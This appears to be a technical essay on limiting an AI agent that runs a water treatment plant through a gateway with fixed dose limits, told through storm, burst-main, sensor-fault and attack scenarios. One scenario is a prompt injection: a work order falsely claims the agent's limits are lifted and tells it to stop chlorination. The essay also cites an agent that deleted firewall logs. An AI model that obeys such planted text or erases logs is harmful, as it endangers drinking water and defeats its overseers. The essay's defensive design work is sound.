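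Inhibits are on the list because staff can forget to remove them, as at Blairlinnans. When the Loch Calder works in Scotland lost chlorine dosing twice in January 2024, an inhibit left over from the first loss prevented an automatic shutdown during the second, according to DWQR's *Incident Summary Loch Calder WTW Loss of Disinfection*.

The last item stops the agent from changing the evidence about its own work. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* describes a similar restriction in which the agent can write to only one project in the laboratory notebook, so it can't alter or select the measurements used to score its mirrors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend denying agents write access to logs and forbidding them to change their own privileges.

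### A storm

The quality of river water can change within hours. At Blair, Nebraska, rain and melting ice raised the cloudiness of the Missouri from about 20 units to 420 in less than a day, according to *Chlorine taste in Blair’s water addressed by public works director*. The treatment plant used more chemicals, including chlorine, and the water tasted unpleasant.

Suppose a storm raises chlorine consumption at the example plant from 1.0 to 1.8 mg/L. The agent can read a sensor that measures organic matter in the filtered water, so it detects the change early. The residuals below assume, as before, that the contact tank behaves like five well-mixed tanks in a row.

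| Time | Residual at the outlet | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | 1.00 mg/L | Storm water reaches the chlorine dosing point |
| 6:05 | 1.00 mg/L | The agent asks for a dose of 2.8 mg/L; the gateway refuses and offers 2.1, which the agent accepts |
| 7:18 | 0.90 mg/L | Calculated consumption passes 1.1 mg/L; the gateway suspends the agent's control of the dose and calls the operator |
| 7:45 | 0.79 mg/L | The operator, who answered at 7:30, approves 2.8 mg/L |
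| 8:55 | 0.56 mg/L | The residual reaches its lowest point, with a CT of 40 |
| 9:34 | 0.63 mg/L | CT returns to 45 |

The agent may on its own raise the dose by 0.1 mg/L. The gateway blocks the larger increase, and the plant runs at 2.1 mg/L for an hour and 40 minutes. If nobody had answered by 7:38, the ordinary dosing loop would have taken over, but it relies on the same late reading from the outlet.

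The envelope handles this situation badly. The agent asked for the right dose at 6:05, and the refusal delayed it until 7:45. CT was below the required 45 for more than an hour. The gateway didn't call anyone at 6:05 because it calculates consumption at the outlet, where the water still looked normal.

### A burst main at 3 a.m.

This is the burst from the escalation example, an hour later. It lowers the reservoir from 3.5 m at 0.75 m an hour, so the level would reach the 2.0 m limit at 5:00.

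| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | The east main bursts |
| 3:05 | The agent sees low pressure in the town and raises the booster setpoint from 6.0 to 6.1 bar, which the envelope permits |
| 3:10 | The reservoir level confirms the burst; the gateway calls the first operator and refuses another pressure increase |
| 3:25 | The second operator answers |
| 3:40 | After checking flows and pressures from home, the operator leaves for the site |
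| 4:30 | The operator closes the isolation valve |
| 4:35 | The reservoir stops falling, at 2.3 m |

Raising the booster pump's pressure doesn't help, because it supplies a different district and draws from the same reservoir. The agent may still lower the pressure, within its limits. It can't start the standby pump. The gateway would do that at 3:30 if nobody answered.

The gateway must call people who can come. When a chlorine pump failed at Alligin in August 2024, the control centre reached one operator at 9:11 p.m., but that person had exceeded the legal limit on working time. The centre called a second operator at 9:20, who had a two-hour journey, and the works kept running without chlorine dosing, according to DWQR. A two-hour journey would also be too long for the example plant. An operator who left at 3:40 would arrive at 5:40, after the reservoir had passed 2.0 m even with the standby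 pump running. The on-call list should therefore include each person's travel time and hours already worked.

The operator also has to decide whether the water is safe to drink. Low pressure can let in groundwater through leaks and suck water back from customers' plumbing, as EPA's *Loss of Pressure in Drinking Water Systems in Wyoming* explains. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Guidance for Responding to Water Main Breaks or Pressure Loss Events* requires a drinking-water advisory and a call to the state duty officer after a widespread loss of pressure. After a local loss, the utility may waive the advisory if a thorough field assessment supports that, but an agent can't carry out the assessment.

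Other calls may be urgent too. Pennsylvania requires a report within an hour of discovery if pressure is lost and there is evidence or a high risk of contamination, according to draft guidance from the state's DEP. A cautious utility would count that hour from 3:10, when its software confirmed the burst. Georgia EPD's *Boil Water Advisory* tells utilities to contact the county health department and emergency managers as well as the state.

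The agent can help by listing gauges that read below 1.4 bar and drafting the public notice, which can take more than two hours. DC Water told EPA at 11:50 p.m. that it was issuing a boil-water advisory, but didn't send EPA the draft for review until 1:56 a.m. (DC Water, 2018).

### A blocked sample line

At 10 a.m. the sample line to the first chlorine analyser starts to block, and the analyser's reading falls by 0.01 mg/L a minute. The true residual stays at 1.0 mg/L. The second analyser has its own sample line and reads correctly.

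| Time | First analyser | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 0.95 mg/L | The agent raises the dose from 2.0 to 2.1 mg/L |
| 10:11 | 0.89 mg/L | Calculated consumption passes 1.1 mg/L; the gateway suspends dose changes and calls the operator, who is on site |
| 10:21 | 0.79 mg/L | The analysers differ by more than 0.2 mg/L; the gateway restores the dose to 2.0 mg/L |
| 10:30 | 0.70 mg/L | The operator measures 1.0 mg/L with a portable instrument and starts clearing the line |

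The agent may make only the first small increase in chlorine dose on its own. Over 16 minutes, the extra chlorine raises the outlet residual by about 0.01 mg/L. The plant then runs at its last trusted dose until a person gives control back to the agent.

At 10:11 the gateway can't yet distinguish this fault from a storm, because the analysers still agree within the permitted 0.2 mg/L. It should therefore hold the dose until it has enough evidence to choose a fallback.

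*2017 – Eidsvold (Queensland) – Chlorine* describes a simpler version of this fault. Someone isolated an analyser for maintenance and didn't reconnect it, so the chlorine pump kept dosing to reach its setpoint. The council later added a second analyser, linked to SCADA. For AI that updates control logic, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) likewise suggests using an alternative sensor to create a point for human intervention.

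The gateway's message should include the current control mode, because the person who responds needs to know how the plant is running. In the overdose at Glassford, a false zero reading drove the pumps to their maximum. Staff had switched the dosing to residual control the day before, and according to DWQR, the control centre didn't know.

Maintenance shouldn't stop the call either. DWQR's *Incident Summary Marchbank WTW Loss of disinfection* describes a fall in chlorine in June 2025. The control centre didn't call anyone about it because it had an open log for contractors working on the site.

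### A work order that lifts the limits

At 1 p.m. the agent reads a work order for a pump test. One line says that the process engineer has lifted the agent's limits until Friday and that it should set the chlorine dose to zero.

Suppose the agent believes this and asks for a dose of zero. The gateway refuses because the envelope hasn't changed, and offers 1.9 mg/L, the nearest value it would accept. The agent takes it, and after the four-hour wait could lower the dose to 1.8 mg/L, which would leave a residual of 0.8 mg/L and a CT of 58. The attacker has gained a little influence over the plant, but the water is still disinfected.

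If the agent then tries to edit its envelope, the gateway refuses again and immediately alerts the operator, since the agent has no legitimate reason to issue that command. The alert includes the work order number and the refused commands. The operator stops the agent, asks the engineer whether the order is genuine, and removes it from the system so that no other agent reads it. Meanwhile, the plant runs on its normal dosing loop.

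The gateway never has to determine whether the text is honest. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for agents on electricity grids, also bases its decision on a command's predicted physical effect, regardless of which prompt produced it.

The agent might also save "limits lifted" in its memory and try again the next day. *Mimir* (2026), an irrigation system, lets memory influence the agent's later reasoning but not expand what the controller permits. The example plant's gateway would similarly refuse a dose of zero each time the agent requested it, though somebody should still clear the false entry.

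To change the limits, the engineer would have to approve a new envelope, which would then be loaded into the gateway. A change announced only in a work order would be refused, whether it came from the engineer or the attacker.

### The same agent told to "manage the system"

Now suppose the agent runs under an operator's account with a grant that reads "manage the system".

| Situation | With the envelope | With the broad grant |
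|---|---|---|
| Storm | CT falls to 40 and stays below 45 for more than an hour | The agent can set 2.8 mg/L at 6:05, which keeps the residual near 1.0 if its estimate is right |
| Burst main | The agent makes one useless pressure increase | It can start the standby pump 25 minutes earlier, but can also suppress the low-level alarm |
| Blocked sample line | The dose is 0.1 mg/L too high for 16 minutes | It can raise the dose to 5 mg/L, which leaves a true residual of 4.0 |
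| False work order | The dose can fall to 1.8 mg/L | It can stop the chlorine, and 417 m³ of undisinfected water an hour follows once the tank has cleared |

The broad grant gives a better result in the storm and might do so in the burst, but both advantages depend on the agent being right. In the other two situations the agent is wrong, and the account allows it to act on its mistake at full scale.

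The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example similar to the false work order. An organisation gives a software-patching agent broad write access. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make unsafe actions by agents more likely. "Manage the system" is an ambiguous instruction, and an operator's account enforces few boundaries.

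### Revising the envelope after the storm

The engineer could fix the storm problem by raising the agent's maximum dose to 2.8 mg/L, but that limit would also apply on dry days. A better revision adds one command for storms:

*If the organic-matter sensor shows a storm, the agent may raise the dose to 2.6 mg/L in one step, once in 24 hours and for at most six hours. The gateway calls the operator at the same time.*

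A dose of 2.6 mg/L is acceptable whether or not the sensor is right. If the water consumes 1.8 mg/L, the residual is 0.8 and CT is 58. If the sensor is wrong and consumption is still 1.0, the residual is 1.6 mg/L, the highest the agent may aim for. Even if consumption were only 0.8, the residual would be 1.8, still below the alarm at 2.0. The operator can approve 2.8 or cancel the increase without hurrying.

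A trigger based on a cloudiness sensor would have worked at Blair but might have missed the conditions at the Cohuna plant in Australia. Bowles (2024) reports that the water there was strongly coloured but only slightly cloudy, and had so much dissolved organic matter that the plant needed its maximum chlorine dose.

The revision should also fix a conflict between two rules. By 8:18 in the storm, the residual had been below 0.7 mg/L for 15 minutes, which would have started the fallback. The ordinary loop would then have taken over the dose the operator had set half an hour earlier and probably raised it again before the first increase reached the outlet. For four hours after an approved change, the gateway should call the operator again instead of switching to the loop.

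Some decisions should stay with people. In July 2021, the Loch Calder works shut down after its chlorine dosing failed, and the reservoirs it supplied began to run low. According to DWQR, staff restarted the flow and added chlorine to the tanks by hand, then shut the works down again an hour later because they still hadn't found the fault. They had to weigh poorly disinfected water against no water, and anyone writing an envelope in advance would have little basis for making that choice.

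Four people would sign the revision at the example plant:

| Signer | What the signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Process engineer | The new limits follow from the plant's records, including several past storms |
| Senior operator | Staff can respond to the extra calls |
| Control engineer | The gateway passed tests with a real storm and a false sensor reading |
| Utility manager | The utility accepts the remaining risk until the expiry date |

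Water utilities already use similar procedures for other control changes. The *Control Systems Change Management Form* (2023) from Urban Utilities, an Australian utility, includes a risk assessment, a signature from a process or network representative, and approval and expiry dates.

The regulator may also have to approve the change. Ontario's Ministry of the Environment, Conservation and Parks lets municipal utilities repair and maintain SCADA systems without its approval, but alterations must comply with an approval it has issued. The example plant should ask its own regulator whether a new dose limit counts as maintenance or as an alteration.

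The engineer should add the new rule to the agent's prompt as well as to the gateway. An agent that doesn't know about the storm command would keep requesting 2.8 mg/L and accepting 2.1. In one part of Joo and Kim's experiment, models diagnosing past incidents could search the plant's operating journal but did so in only 4 of 80 trials. They used the journal's lessons much better when the prompt included them.
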